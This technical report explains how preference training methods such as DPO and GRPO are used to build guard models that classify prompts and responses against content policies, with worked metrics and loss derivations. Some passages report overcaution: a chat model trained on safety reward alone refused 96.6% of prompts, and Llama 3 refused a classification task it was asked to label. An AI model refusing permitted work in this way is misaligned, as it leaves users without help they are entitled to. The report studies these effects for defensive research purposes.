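# Preference Training for Content Classification and for Response Generation

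## Two tasks and the training methods they share

Companies that offer AI products use language models for two jobs. A chat model writes responses to users. A guard model checks whether a prompt or response breaks a content policy, the operator's written rules on prohibited content. Developers often build the guard model by further training a chat model to classify.

Preference training was developed mainly for response generation. Usually, people read two responses to the same prompt and pick the better one, and the developer then trains the model to write more responses like the ones they picked. Researchers have since used the same methods to train guard models, which classify content as safe or unsafe and, where the task requires it, identify the category of harm.

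The same request can be used for both response generation and content classification. In *Refining Input Guardrails*, Kazemi Rad, Nghiem and colleagues (2025) trained chat models to screen user requests. One of their training items reads "Write a short story on evading law enforcement during a high-speed chase". A chat model can respond with a comic story or a tense one, and readers will judge its quality. A guard model only has to decide whether the request breaks the policy, which prohibited fraudulent, illegal and malicious requests, as well as jailbreaks, which are prompts that try to get a model past its safety rules. Mixtral 8x7B Instruct, an openly available chat model, answered No, on the grounds that the topic was controversial but writing a story about it was neither illegal nor fraudulent. The researchers marked this as wrong, and their corrected answer treats the request as an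 implicit plea for help with a crime and gives the verdict Yes.

Many readers would agree with Mixtral, and under another policy they would be right. A service for novelists could exempt invented crimes from its rules, which would make the same twelve words safe. Because the correct verdict depends on both the request and the policy, Liu, Lu and colleagues (2025), in the Meta study *Scaling Reinforcement Learning for Content Moderation with Large Language Models*, define moderation as estimating the probability that a given piece of content violates a given policy. They put the policy's text in the model's prompt next to the content.

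Models have trouble following the policy they are given. *SingGuard* (2026), which presents a guard model for text and images, includes a test that supplies a set of rules with each item. In two of the test's four parts, those rules reverse the item's default label. Qwen3-VL-8B, a general-purpose model, was right on 94.4% of the items that were safe both by default and under the supplied rules, but on only 38.0% of those that the rules newly prohibited. Some of that gap comes from a general tendency to answer "safe", since the same model caught only 52.4% of the items that were unsafe both by default and under the supplied rules. The SingGuard model in its slow mode shows the effect of the reversal more clearly. When the rules reversed the label, its accuracy fell from 75.8% to 57.0% on items where the right answer was "unsafe", and from 91.6% to 72.2% where it was "safe". *PolicyShiftGuard*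 (2026) reports the same weakness for images, where models often detect risky content but do not consistently revise the verdict when a different policy applies. *DynaGuard* (2025) addresses the problem with training data made up of 40,000 custom policies and simulated conversations that follow or violate them.

### The training methods in plain words

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains a model to reproduce a target output. For a chat model, the target is a good response that somebody has written. For a guard, it is the correct label, or an explanation followed by the label. SFT fits open-ended writing awkwardly. The course text *Natural Language Processing* (2026) points out that generation tasks have no single correct answer, so any one target is a somewhat arbitrary choice among many. *A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models* (Srivastava and Aggarwal,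 2025) adds that SFT works word by word, so it improves qualities of the whole response, such as helpfulness, only indirectly.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) deals with this by replacing the target with a score. It usually has three stages. First, the developer applies SFT. Next, people compare pairs of responses, and the developer trains a separate reward model on their choices. The reward model assigns a number to any response, with higher numbers for the responses people chose. In the last stage, the chat model writes new responses, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely. A penalty keeps the chat model close to a reference model, normally a frozen copy from the end of the first stage. Without this penalty, the chat model can drift into gibberish that scores well because of flaws in the reward model.

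RLHF takes a lot of compute and can be unstable. Direct preference optimization (DPO) removes the reward model and the reinforcement learning stage. For each pair of outputs, it raises the probability of the chosen one relative to the rejected one, measuring both against the reference model. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (Liu, Fang and colleagues, 2025) describes DPO as a way to turn preference learning back into a supervised problem, with a fixed dataset and a loss to minimise.

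Kahneman-Tversky optimization (KTO) goes further and replaces the pairs with a single good or bad mark on each output. Its loss function draws on prospect theory, developed by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, who found that people weigh losses more heavily than gains. Single marks are easier to collect than pairs, and for a guard, a labelled dataset nearly supplies them already, since each verdict can be marked right or wrong by comparing it with the label.

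Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) is a reinforcement learning method. It samples several complete outputs, called rollouts, for one input and scores each. It then reinforces those that score above the group's average and suppresses those below it. GRPO uses this average in place of the extra network that an older algorithm, proximal policy optimization, needs, which is often as large as the model being trained. Suppose a guard produces eight rollouts on the car-chase request, three ending in Yes and five in No. If the researchers' label is Yes, GRPO makes the three more likely and the five less likely. If all eight had ended in the same verdict, and only the verdict was scored, every score would equal the average and the guard would learn nothing from the item.

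The scores in that example come from a label, not from anyone's preference between two texts. Srivastava and Aggarwal distinguish between rewards that a model has learned from human judgements and "verifiable" rewards that a program computes by checking an answer. GRPO accepts either. The methods in this family are therefore more alike in how they train a model than in where their feedback comes from, and "preference training" is a loose name for them.

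### Where the two tasks part ways

A chat prompt has many acceptable answers, while an item given to a guard model has one correct label. The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) presents the central idea of preference training as asking which of two responses is better, instead of asking for one ideal response. A guard's task does have an ideal answer, at least in principle. *GuardReasoner* (Liu, Gao and colleagues, 2025) defines the task as three yes-or-no questions: whether the prompt is harmful, whether the response is harmful, and whether the response refuses the request. People decide what counts as a correct label. At Meta, policy makers label a few hundred examples to set the standard, then spend a couple of months training expert reviewers to apply it. When a guard also explains its verdict, more than one explanation can be acceptable. Kazemi Rad and colleagues show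 two explanations that reach the same correct verdict and prefer the shorter one, which is a judgement of response quality like those made about chat responses.

Preference data also compare responses within one prompt, while a guard needs a rule that holds across all prompts. Suppose a reward model gives two car-chase stories scores of 7 and 5, and two answers to a tax question scores of 3 and 1. The human comparisons support the gap of two within each pair, but they contain no information about how the 7 compares with the 3. Adding a hundred points to both stories' scores would still fit every comparison. This doesn't matter for a chat model, because it never has to choose between a story and a tax answer. A guard, however, applies the same cut-off to its scores for the car-chase request and for a request to write a phishing email, so those scores have to be on one scale.

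The two tasks also differ in how much each mistake matters. RLHF raises the average reward, which a slightly dull story lowers only a little. A guard can make two kinds of error: it can miss a violation or raise a false alarm on a harmless request. Kazemi Rad and colleagues consider a miss more serious, because it lets a malicious request through, while a false alarm leaves a customer dissatisfied. Operators will disagree about how to weigh the two errors, so *OpenGuardrails* (2025) describes a moderation system in which each request can carry its own list of prohibited categories and its own sensitivity setting. A plain preference pair records which output is better but not by how much, so it cannot show how serious each error is.

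The two tasks also differ in whether a refusal is acceptable. A chat model should decline to explain how to build a suicide vest, but a classifier should label the request. When Kazemi Rad and colleagues asked Llama 3 8B Instruct, one of Meta's chat models, to classify that request, it replied that it could not provide information on illegal or harmful activities. The model had detected the danger but failed the task, because the downstream software needed a Yes or a No. Before any tuning, 16.8% of this model's outputs broke the required format, counting all formatting failures and not only refusals.

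### How to measure a guard

Suppose a guard screens 1,000 requests, of which 100 break the policy.

| | Guard flags it | Guard passes it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breaks the policy | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Does not break the policy | 30 | 870 | 900 |
| Total | 120 | 880 | 1,000 |

Precision is the share of flagged items that are true violations, here 90 of 120, or 75%. Recall, which some researchers call the detection rate, is the share of violations that the guard flags, here 90 of 100, or 90%. The false positive rate is the share of harmless items that the guard flags, here 30 of 900, or 3.3%. Accuracy is 96%, but this overstates how well the guard performs, because a guard that flagged nothing would reach 90%.

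F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, so it stays low if either is low. Here it is 0.82. F1 is usually the main figure reported. For example, Artificial Analysis, a firm that benchmarks AI models, ranked guards by average F1 on three open datasets in a comparison with the chip maker NVIDIA. F1 depends on which class counts as positive, and *GuardReasoner* follows the common practice of treating harmful items as positive.

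F1 also depends on how common violations are in the test set, so a useless guard can get a passable score. Kazemi Rad and colleagues ran PromptGuard, a small jailbreak detector from Meta, on jailbreaks and harmless requests. It flagged 98.2% of the jailbreaks but also 99.8% of the harmless requests, and its F1 was still 63.8%. At the same rates, the 1,000 requests in the table would yield 98 true flags and 898 false ones, for an F1 of about 18%.

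All these figures are for a guard whose threshold is already set. Many guards produce a score, and the operator picks the threshold above which an item counts as a violation. A lower threshold catches more violations but raises more false alarms. Plotting precision against recall at every threshold gives a curve, and the area under it summarises how well the scores rank violations above harmless items. The area is 1.0 for a perfect ranking and roughly the share of violations in the data for random scores, which is 0.1 in the example.

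Operators who cannot tolerate many false flags look at one point on that curve. R@P90 is the share of violations the guard catches when the threshold is set so that 90% of flagged items are true violations. If a stricter threshold cut the guard's flags to 70, of which 63 were correct, precision would be 90% and R@P90 would be 0.63. R@P90 can be very low even when the area under the curve is fairly high. On one of Meta's moderation tasks, Liu and colleagues obtained scores from the same model in two ways. One gave an area of 0.77 and an R@P90 of 0.05, and the other gave an area of 0.89 and an R@P90 of 0.59.

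A guard is calibrated if its scores match observed frequencies, so that about 80% of the items it scores at 0.8 are violations. Calibration is separate from ranking, since halving every score would ruin the calibration but leave the ranking, the curve and R@P90 unchanged. It matters when an operator wants to set the threshold according to how bad each kind of error is. If a miss is ten times as bad as a false alarm, the operator should flag anything with more than a one-in-eleven chance of being a violation, which only works if the scores are real probabilities.

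### What has to carry over

Preference training is easy to apply to verdicts. In *GuardReasoner*, Liu and colleagues run DPO on pairs in which the chosen output is an explanation with a correct verdict and the rejected output is an explanation with a wrong one, and they give extra weight to the items that the model most often gets wrong. But a pair built on the car-chase request shows only that Yes is better than No for that request under that policy. It doesn't show where the boundary lies for the next request or how serious a miss would be, and SFT on the label would have supplied the same correct answer without a rejected output. This leaves open which parts of preference training carry over to classification and which must change before a guard learns more than its labels alone would teach it.

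## How guard models turn a risk taxonomy into a verdict

Before training a guard model, the developer has to choose the form of its verdict. This form determines the training loss and how much work it takes to add a category of harm later.

### One item through Llama Guard

Many later guards follow the pattern of Meta's Llama Guard. Inan, Upasani and colleagues (2023) built it by training Llama 2 7B, a general language model, to answer a prompt with four parts. The first part is the task, which is to check either the user's messages or the AI's. The second is the policy, a numbered list of risk categories with a description of what each one allows and prohibits. The third is the conversation, and the fourth is a set of instructions on the output format.

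In one worked example, a user asks how to buy a tiger in America, and the AI suggests stealing one from the zoo. The correct output is "safe" if the task is to check the user's message, but if the task is to check the AI's reply, it is "unsafe" on the first line and "O3", the code for Criminal Planning, on the second. If the content violates several categories, the second line lists them all.

The guard also provides a score. A language model assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next, and "safe" and "unsafe" are each a single token. The score is the probability that the first token of the guard's output is "unsafe". Suppose the model gives 0.72 to "unsafe", 0.24 to "safe" and 0.04 to other tokens. The operator can use 0.72 as the score, or divide it by 0.96, the combined probability of the two labels, to get 0.75.

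This score covers the whole policy. To score a single category, Inan and colleagues put only that category in the prompt and read the first token again, so scoring all six of their categories separately takes six runs.

They trained the model with SFT. The loss adds up, over every token of the correct output, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to that token:

$$L = -\sum_t \log p(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

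Here *x* is the prompt and *y_t* is the token at position *t* of the correct output. To build the training data, Inan and colleagues took the first human message of each conversation in Anthropic's preference dataset on harmlessness and discarded the rest, including the preferences. A Llama model wrote new responses, and Meta's red team, which usually probes models for weaknesses, labelled 13,997 pairs of prompts and responses.

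The researchers wanted the verdict to depend on the categories in the prompt, so they altered some training examples. In some, they removed categories that the item did not violate and kept the label. In others, they removed every category that the item did violate and changed the label to "safe". They also shuffled the category numbers so that the model could not memorise that O3 means crime. The model therefore learned from ordinary labels, without any rejected outputs, that the same text can be safe under one policy and unsafe under another.

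Two guards from 2024, Google's ShieldGemma and the Allen Institute for AI's WildGuard, also build on language models. According to *GSPR* (Li, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), each was trained on one fixed taxonomy, with four policies for ShieldGemma and 14 for WildGuard. Researchers still use these older guards as baselines. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (Qwen Team, 2025), which presents a family of guards from Alibaba, compares average F1 scores on seven English sets of prompts. WildGuard averages 85.8 and the 9B ShieldGemma 70.4. Llama Guard 4 averages 75.9, lower than the 79.4 of its smaller predecessor, the 8B Llama Guard 3.

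### Other forms of output

A language model's last layer produces a probability for every token in its vocabulary. A developer can replace this layer with a classification head, which has only a few outputs. Deng, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing LLM Safety Through a Theoretical Minimax Game Lens*, did this with a model of half a billion parameters to build a guard called DuoGuard. Its head has twelve outputs, one for each harm category, and each is a separate probability between 0 and 1. The correct answer for a safe item is zero on all twelve. The loss is binary cross-entropy, summed over the categories:

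$$L = -\sum_{c=1}^{12} \left[ y_c \log p_c + (1-y_c)\log(1-p_c) \right]$$

The label *y_c* is 1 if the item violates category *c* and 0 if it doesn't, and *p_c* is the model's probability for that category. A single run gives all twelve scores.

DuoGuard uses DPO to train a second model, the generator, rather than the guard. The generator rewrites labelled examples in English, French, German and Spanish. Rewrites that the guard misclassifies become the chosen outputs, and those it classifies correctly become the rejected outputs. DPO on these pairs trains the generator to produce harder examples, and the guard then learns from the misclassified ones with binary cross-entropy. The generator may accidentally turn a harmful request into a harmless one. The guard's "safe" verdict then counts as an error, and the rewrite enters the training data with the wrong label. Deng and colleagues use filtering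 and self-judgement to keep the process stable.

DuoGuard averaged an F1 of 74.9 on six English test sets, compared with 63.4 for the 8B version of Llama Guard 3. More than half of that gap comes from one set, RTP-LX, where DuoGuard scored 91.7 and Llama Guard 3 scored 48.5. Llama Guard 3 scored higher on two of the other five sets.

Classification heads can also work on unfinished text. Stream Qwen3Guard, a version of Qwen3Guard, gives a verdict after every token a chat model writes, so an operator can stop a response partway through. According to *SalamahBench* (2026), a safety benchmark for Arabic, this version has two heads, one for safety and one for the harm category.

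Some guards are much smaller. Islam and Surdeanu (2026), in *A Lightweight Explainable Guardrail for Prompt Safety*, built theirs, LEG, on an encoder, a model that reads text but doesn't generate any. It has between 22 million and 304 million parameters. One head classifies the prompt as safe or unsafe, and the other marks the words that explain the verdict. The loss for the verdict is

$$L = \left[1 + \delta (1-p)^{\gamma}\right] \times \text{CE}$$

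CE is ordinary cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the correct label. The factor *δ* runs from 0 to almost 1 and measures how strongly the prompt's words are associated with the correct label across the training data. The exponent *γ* sets how quickly the extra penalty fades as *p* rises. The extra penalty is almost zero when the model is confident and correct, but it can nearly double the loss when the model is badly wrong and the prompt's words are strongly associated with the correct label.

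The largest LEG model, trained on the AEGIS 2.0 dataset, reached an F1 of 87.5 on that dataset's test set, compared with 86.8 for an 8B guard. A baseline of LEG's own size scored 87.4, so LEG's more elaborate design made little difference there. On the test set of another dataset, WildGuardMix, the same LEG model scored only 79.0, while a LEG model trained on WildGuardMix reached 87.7. A small guard can therefore do well on data like its training data but much worse on other data.

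Other guards, such as GuardReasoner, write an explanation before the verdict. SFT on these outputs uses the same loss as Llama Guard. If the explanation has 200 tokens and the verdict has one, the verdict supplies only one of the 201 terms in the loss. Preference training and reinforcement learning can instead score the whole output by whether its verdict is correct. Li and colleagues do this with GRPO.

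Explanations take time to generate, so Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *DT-Guard*, train a guard partly on explanations but have it output only labels when deployed. The first label gives the intent behind the text (normal, risky or attack), the second the category and the third the safety verdict. Because the verdict comes last, the model conditions it on the intent and category labels it has already generated, and the first token's probability no longer serves as the safety score.

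OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) describes two open-weight guards, released in October 2025, that are designed to apply whatever policy a developer gives them. The developer puts the policy in the system message, which normally holds the operator's instructions, and the content to be judged in the user message. The model reasons about the policy, then gives its verdict in the format the policy requests. According to OpenAI's *User guide for gpt-oss-safeguard*, this can be a bare 0 or 1, a verdict with the code of the broken rule, or a verdict with a short rationale. One sample output includes the line "confidence: high", which the model writes as text and is not a probability like Llama Guard's score.

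These models differ in degree from guards such as Llama Guard, which the guide calls "prebaked" because they have built-in definitions of what is unsafe. The difference comes from how each model was trained and how much it reasons. Llama Guard's prompt has contained an editable policy since 2023, and Inan and colleagues reported some success using new policies without further training.

In *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025), OpenAI tested the two models by giving them several policies at once and counting an item as correct only if the verdict was right under every policy. The larger model scored 46.3%, compared with 32.5% for the general model it came from and 52.2% for Safety Reasoner, OpenAI's internal guard. OpenAI says that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good labels can still outperform gpt-oss-safeguard. Using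 a written policy avoids collecting those labels but may reduce accuracy.

The designs also differ in what it takes to add a category and in how much computation each decision needs.

| Design | Adding a category | Cost per decision |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard type | Add text to the prompt, with two to four examples or further training if needed | One run over the policy and content for a score, plus a few tokens for the category codes |
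| Classification head (DuoGuard) | Add an output, label items for it and retrain | One run and no generated text. Deng and colleagues measured 16.5 ms per input, against 58.9 ms for Llama Guard 3 8B |
| Small encoder (LEG) | Add outputs, label items and retrain, since the published model has no harm categories | One run through at most 304 million parameters |
| Reasoning before the verdict | Add text to the prompt for GSPR. GuardReasoner has no harm categories | A full explanation, token by token. Islam and Surdeanu put GuardReasoner's memory use at up to 78 GB |
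| Policy read at run time (gpt-oss-safeguard) | Edit the policy | Reasoning and a verdict, token by token |

The larger gpt-oss-safeguard model uses 5.1 billion of its 117 billion parameters for each token, according to its model card, OpenAI's *gpt-oss-safeguard-120b*. The model fits on one high-end graphics processor, but its reasoning is still too slow and expensive to run on every message on a large platform. For its internal guard, OpenAI addresses this by using small classifiers to select the content that needs a closer look. Even so, safety reasoning has used as much as 16% of total compute in some of OpenAI's recent launches.

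Editing a policy is easy, but the model may not apply the new rule. The SingGuard tests measured how often a model keeps an item's default label when the supplied rules reverse it. OpenAI recommends policies of 400 to 600 tokens and has found that each additional policy in the prompt lowers accuracy slightly.

### How developers structure a taxonomy

The simplest taxonomy is a flat list from which each item gets one label. *ExpGuard* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) uses 13 harm categories and an "Unharmful" label for a guard aimed at finance, medicine and law. Categories like these overlap. A threat against an ethnic group could count as violence, harassment or hate speech. To label their data, Choi and colleagues asked three language models to choose a category and kept an item only if at least two chose the same one. They therefore discarded an item that all three models called unsafe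 if each picked a different category. The filter removed 4.8% of the items they had generated for the three specialist fields.

Allowing several labels per item avoids some of the problems caused by overlapping categories. Llama Guard can list every category that an item violates, and DuoGuard scores each category separately. Overlap can still require a rule about which category takes priority. In Llama Guard's taxonomy, for example, Criminal Planning applies only when no other category fits.

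A hierarchy divides categories into more specific rules. OpenAI's sample policy on dangerous activities for teenagers groups content that promotes dangerous challenges under DC1, where DC1.a covers glorification, DC1.b covers encouragement and DC1.c covers social pressure. All three lead to the same verdict, so a guard that confuses DC1.a with DC1.b still blocks the right content.

Severity levels describe how bad an item is, separately from the kind of harm. Qwen3Guard has nine categories and three levels: safe, controversial and unsafe. Content is controversial when its harmfulness depends on the context or the operator's policy. The operator treats controversial items as unsafe in strict mode and as safe in loose mode.

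The Qwen Team had few examples of controversial content, so they used models to create the labels. They split the training data in half and trained two models on each half, with different proportions of safe and unsafe examples, so that one model was stricter than the other. Each pair then labelled the half it hadn't been trained on, and the team marked any item the two models disagreed on as controversial. Their report is inconsistent about which mixture made a model stricter. This procedure finds items close to a model's decision boundary, but it doesn't check whether real policies disagree about them.

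However, the controversial label does seem to capture some differences between policies. ToxicChat, a test set of real user prompts, is labeled permissively, and Aegis is labeled strictly. Without the controversial label, the 4B model scored 71.1 on ToxicChat and 86.1 on Aegis. With it, loose mode raised the ToxicChat score to 80.9, and strict mode raised the Aegis score to 90.9. Using the opposite modes lowered the scores to 66.2 on ToxicChat and 75.3 on Aegis.

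Operators therefore need to know which mode suits their policy. This makes one of the report's headline figures look too favourable, because the 8B model's average F1 of 90.0 on English prompts uses the score from whichever mode did better on each test set. With either mode fixed, the average is about 86, slightly below the 87.0 of PolyGuard-Qwen-7B, an earlier guard in the same comparison.

DT-Guard's middle class, "borderline", instead consists of items that were labelled inconsistently. When a labelling model disagreed with an item's original label, the researchers ran the model three more times. If those three results did not all agree, the item became borderline. These items make up 5.5% of the final data. The inconsistency may come from an ambiguous policy, but it could also come from a confusing text.

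### Near misses and gross errors

The standard token loss depends only on the probability of the correct token, so it doesn't reflect how closely a taxonomy's categories may be related. Suppose the correct code is O3, Criminal Planning, and the model gives it a probability of 0.2. The loss on that token is −ln 0.2, or 1.61, whether the other 0.8 goes to O1, Violence and Hate, or to O2, Sexual Content. Yet with O1 the model has probably detected that the item is dangerous and chosen the wrong category, while with O2 it has misread the item.

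Severity levels have the same problem. If an item is unsafe, a probability of 0.8 on "controversial" produces the same loss as 0.8 on "safe". In strict mode, the first error would have no practical effect because the operator blocks controversial items anyway, but the second would let the item through.

The loss gives the verdict no more weight than the category. For example, the correct output for an item might be "unsafe" followed by the category code O3, which we count as one token, ignoring the line break. One guard gives "unsafe" a probability of 0.2 and, given that word, O3 a probability of 0.9. A second guard gives them 0.9 and 0.2. Both have a total loss of 1.71, but with an ordinary threshold the first guard misses the violation, while the second catches it and reports the wrong category.

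A pretrained model will probably favour related categories because their descriptions are similar, but the loss does not reinforce this tendency. LEG's loss adds weight to hard items, not to harmful errors. Switching to reinforcement learning doesn't solve the problem by itself. Li and colleagues give a category reward of 1 for an exact match and 0 for anything else, so their reward also treats a neighbouring category like an unrelated one. Developers who want near misses to be penalised less have to build the distances between categories into the loss or the reward.

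### What developers disclose about training

The Qwen3Guard Technical Report describes using "vanilla" SFT to train the generative version. The dataset has more than 1.19 million samples, many of them labelled by a vote among Qwen models. The team later used a larger model to correct labelling errors. The report describes no preference training or reinforcement learning for the guard.

They did use reinforcement learning on a chat model, with the guard's verdicts as the reward. When the reward depended only on safety, the chat model's refusal rate in its mode without extended reasoning rose from 12.9% to 96.6% on a test set of mostly harmful prompts. To keep the model useful, the team then added a score for helpfulness and a penalty for refusals. The refusal rate fell to 5.3%, and WildGuard still judged 98.1% of responses safe, up from 64.7% before training. A stricter judge, a large Qwen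 model, rated 86.5% of them safe.

OpenAI trained its guard model Safety Reasoner with reinforcement learning on policy-labelling tasks, rewarding it for matching the judgements of human experts. The reward therefore depended on correct labels, not on preferences about response quality. OpenAI calls gpt-oss-safeguard an open-weight implementation of the same approach, but doesn't state whether the released models went through the same reinforcement stage. It says it put no direct optimisation pressure on those models' reasoning.

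Academic and industry researchers have gone further with preference methods. GSPR starts with SFT on 1,383 explanations and then applies GRPO. DT-Guard uses SFT and then DPO, with pairs built from items on which the model's verdict changed between attempts. The 4B DT-Guard averages an F1 of 0.886 on ten sets of prompts, against 0.852 for the 8B Qwen3Guard. That comparison alone doesn't isolate DPO's contribution, because the two guards also differ in their data, their labels and the order in which they produce a verdict.

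## What a preference loss learns when the answer is a label

GuardReasoner and DT-Guard apply DPO to verdicts, although the DPO loss comes from work on comparing chat responses. Some of the consequences follow from the loss formula alone.

### From comparisons to a loss

RLHF and DPO usually rely on the same model of how people choose between two responses, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It assumes that every response *y* to a prompt *x* has a hidden reward *r(x, y)*, and that only the difference between two rewards affects the choice:

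$$P(y_1 \text{ preferred to } y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(t) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}$$

To train a reward model, a developer minimises −log *σ* of the difference between the chosen response's score and the rejected response's score. The function *σ* turns any number into a probability. A difference of 0 gives 50%, and a difference of 2 gives 88%.

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, showed how to skip the reward model. In RLHF, the number *β* sets the size of the penalty for moving away from the reference model, so a small *β* lets the model move further. The model *π\** with the highest average reward after this penalty has a known form:

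$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}\;\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}{Z(x)}$$

Solving for the reward gives

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

*Z(x)* is a sum over every possible response, which nobody can compute in practice. But it depends only on the prompt, so it cancels when one reward is subtracted from the other. Putting the difference into the Bradley-Terry model gives the DPO loss for a chosen output *y⁺* and a rejected output *y⁻*:

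$$L_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y^+ \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^+ \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y^- \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^- \mid x)}\right)$$

Rafailov and colleagues call the DPO loss a classification loss, and it does have the form of binary cross-entropy, but it classifies pairs of outputs by which one people preferred. If annotators prefer the more vivid of two replies to the car-chase request, DPO makes the vivid reply more likely, and the model learns nothing about whether the request breaks a policy.

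A developer who wants to train a guard model with a preference loss has to build each preference pair from verdicts, with the correct one as the chosen output. Unlike ordinary cross-entropy, the loss still measures both outputs against the reference model.

### Scores without a common zero

The car-chase and tax scores could not be compared across prompts, and Rafailov and colleagues state the reason exactly: if two reward functions differ only by a term *f(x)* that depends on the prompt, they imply the same preferences. The term appears in both rewards and cancels:

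$$\sigma\big([r(x,y_1)+f(x)] - [r(x,y_2)+f(x)]\big) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2)\big)$$

Both reward functions also lead to the same optimal chat model, so some developers choose *f(x)* for convenience, shifting the rewards to average zero for every prompt. If someone did this to a harmfulness score, a prompt that produced only dangerous responses would have the same average score as one that produced only harmless responses, so no single threshold could separate the two groups.

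If annotators compared pairs of user requests by harmfulness, and the comparisons linked all the requests together, only one constant would remain unknown for the whole dataset. A small set of labelled requests could determine it. Response-quality preferences do not link different requests in this way.

A guard that outputs verdicts avoids the problem differently. "Safe" and "unsafe" are two outputs for the same prompt, so *f(x)* cancels in the difference between their rewards, and that difference is comparable across items. But in DPO, the difference measures how far the guard has moved from the reference model rather than the probability the guard now assigns to a violation.

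### DPO and cross-entropy on a one-token verdict

In the simplest case, a guard answers with one token, "safe" or "unsafe", and these two tokens share all the probability. The comparison below was derived for this report from the DPO formula and is not a published result.

Let *p* be the probability of the correct label and let *z* = log(*p*/(1 − *p*)) be its log-odds. A *z* of 0 means 50%, a *z* of 3 means 95% and a *z* of −3 means 5%. Let *z_ref* be the same quantity for the reference model. The two log ratios in the DPO loss then reduce to *z* − *z_ref*, and the losses are

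$$L_{\text{DPO}} = \log\!\left(1+e^{-\beta(z-z_{\text{ref}})}\right), \qquad L_{\text{CE}} = -\log p = \log\!\left(1+e^{-z}\right)$$

Both losses fall as *z* rises, so both train the guard in the same direction on any one item. They differ in how much weight they give it, which is the slope of the loss:

$$w_{\text{DPO}} = \beta\,\sigma\big(-\beta(z-z_{\text{ref}})\big), \qquad w_{\text{CE}} = \sigma(-z) = 1-p$$

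The cross-entropy weight is the probability the guard assigns to the wrong label. The DPO weight depends only on how far the guard's log-odds between the two labels have moved since training began, so every item starts with the same weight. The table uses *β* = 0.1, the value in *Patching LLM Like Software* (2025), which applied DPO to make chat models safer.

| | Reference model is wrong (*z_ref* = −3) | Reference model is right (*z_ref* = +3) |
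|---|---|---|
| Probability of the correct label at the start | 5% | 95% |
| DPO weight at the start | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Cross-entropy weight at the start | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| Fall in DPO loss if *z* rises by 3 | 0.14 | 0.14 |
| Fall in cross-entropy loss if *z* rises by 3 | 2.36 | 0.05 |

A rise of 3 takes the item on the left from a confident error to an even chance. It takes the item on the right from 95% to 99.8%, which will rarely change a decision. DPO gives both rises equal credit. A higher learning rate would increase both DPO weights but keep them equal.

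The weights also fall slowly. With *β* = 0.1, an item's DPO weight halves only after *z* has risen by 11. The item that began at 95% therefore keeps more than half its initial weight until the guard gives the correct label a probability above 99.9999%.

Rafailov and colleagues explain that DPO gives more weight to pairs that the model's implicit reward ranks in the wrong order, and they found that a version without this weighting could make a model degenerate. But the implicit reward is *β* log(*π*/*π_ref*), which is zero for every output at the start of training. A wrong ranking therefore means that training has raised the rejected output's probability relative to the preferred one's, which can happen even when the model's verdict is correct. Developers who want DPO to concentrate on a guard's errors have to select or weight the hard items themselves.

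The losses also lead to different scores when annotators disagree. Suppose they split 60 to 40 on a type of item, and every vote becomes a training pair. The average DPO loss is lowest when *σ*(*β*(*z* − *z_ref*)) = 0.6, or

$$z = z_{\text{ref}} + \frac{1}{\beta}\log\frac{0.6}{0.4}$$

With *β* = 0.1, the second term is 4.05. If the reference model is neutral, with *z_ref* = 0, the trained guard gives the majority label a probability of 98%, whereas training with cross-entropy gives it 60%, matching the annotators. A guard can become overconfident in this way, but only measurements on real guards can show how large the effect is.

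The result also depends on the reference model. For the same 60–40 split, the majority label gets a probability of 74% if *z_ref* is −3 and 99.9% if it is +3. An item on which annotators split 55 to 45 can outrank one on which they split 60 to 40 if the reference model already favoured the first item's majority label. Which items pass the operator's threshold would then depend partly on the reference model's original predictions.

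The operator can still recover the annotators' 60%, because it equals *σ*(*β*(*z* − *z_ref*)). Computing it would require running the reference model alongside the guard, instead of reading the token's probability directly.

These results assume that training reaches the optimum and that the model is flexible enough to fit it. Developers often stop earlier, which leaves the guard closer to the reference model. If annotators are unanimous, neither loss has a finite optimum, and both keep pushing the probability of the correct label towards 100%. The two losses are identical when *β* = 1 and the reference model gives each label a 50% probability on every item. A reference model already trained on the labels with SFT will not meet the 50% condition.

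When there are only two possible answers, the correct label determines the wrong one, so the rejected output adds no information. If the guard also writes an explanation, a rejected output can show the model a line of reasoning that leads to the wrong verdict. Any advantage that DPO's data have over labels alone must therefore come from the explanations.

### When both outputs become less likely

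A generative guard can output tokens other than its two labels. The DPO loss doesn't depend on the labels' total probability, so it can fall while both labels become less likely. Suppose the correct label, "unsafe", starts with a probability of 0.60 and "safe" with 0.30, and training changes these to 0.20 and 0.01. The ratio between them rises from 2 to 20, so with *β* = 0.1 the loss falls from 0.69 to 0.58. But the correct label is now a third as likely as before, and other tokens have 79% of the probability.

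Razin, Malladi and colleagues call this likelihood displacement in *Unintentional Unalignment* (2024). They tested it on prompts that ask a model whether it agrees with a statement. They first used SFT to train each model to give the preferred one-word answer, then ran DPO on a single prompt. The table shows the largest drop in the chosen token's probability, averaged over ten runs.

| Model | Chosen over rejected | Probability of the chosen token | Tokens that gained |
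|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | Yes over No | 0.96 → 0.27 | Other forms of "yes" |
| OLMo-1B | No over Never | 0.85 → 0.01 | "Yes" and its variants, "No" after a space |
| Llama-3-8B | Yes over No | 0.99 → 0.03 | Other forms of "yes" |
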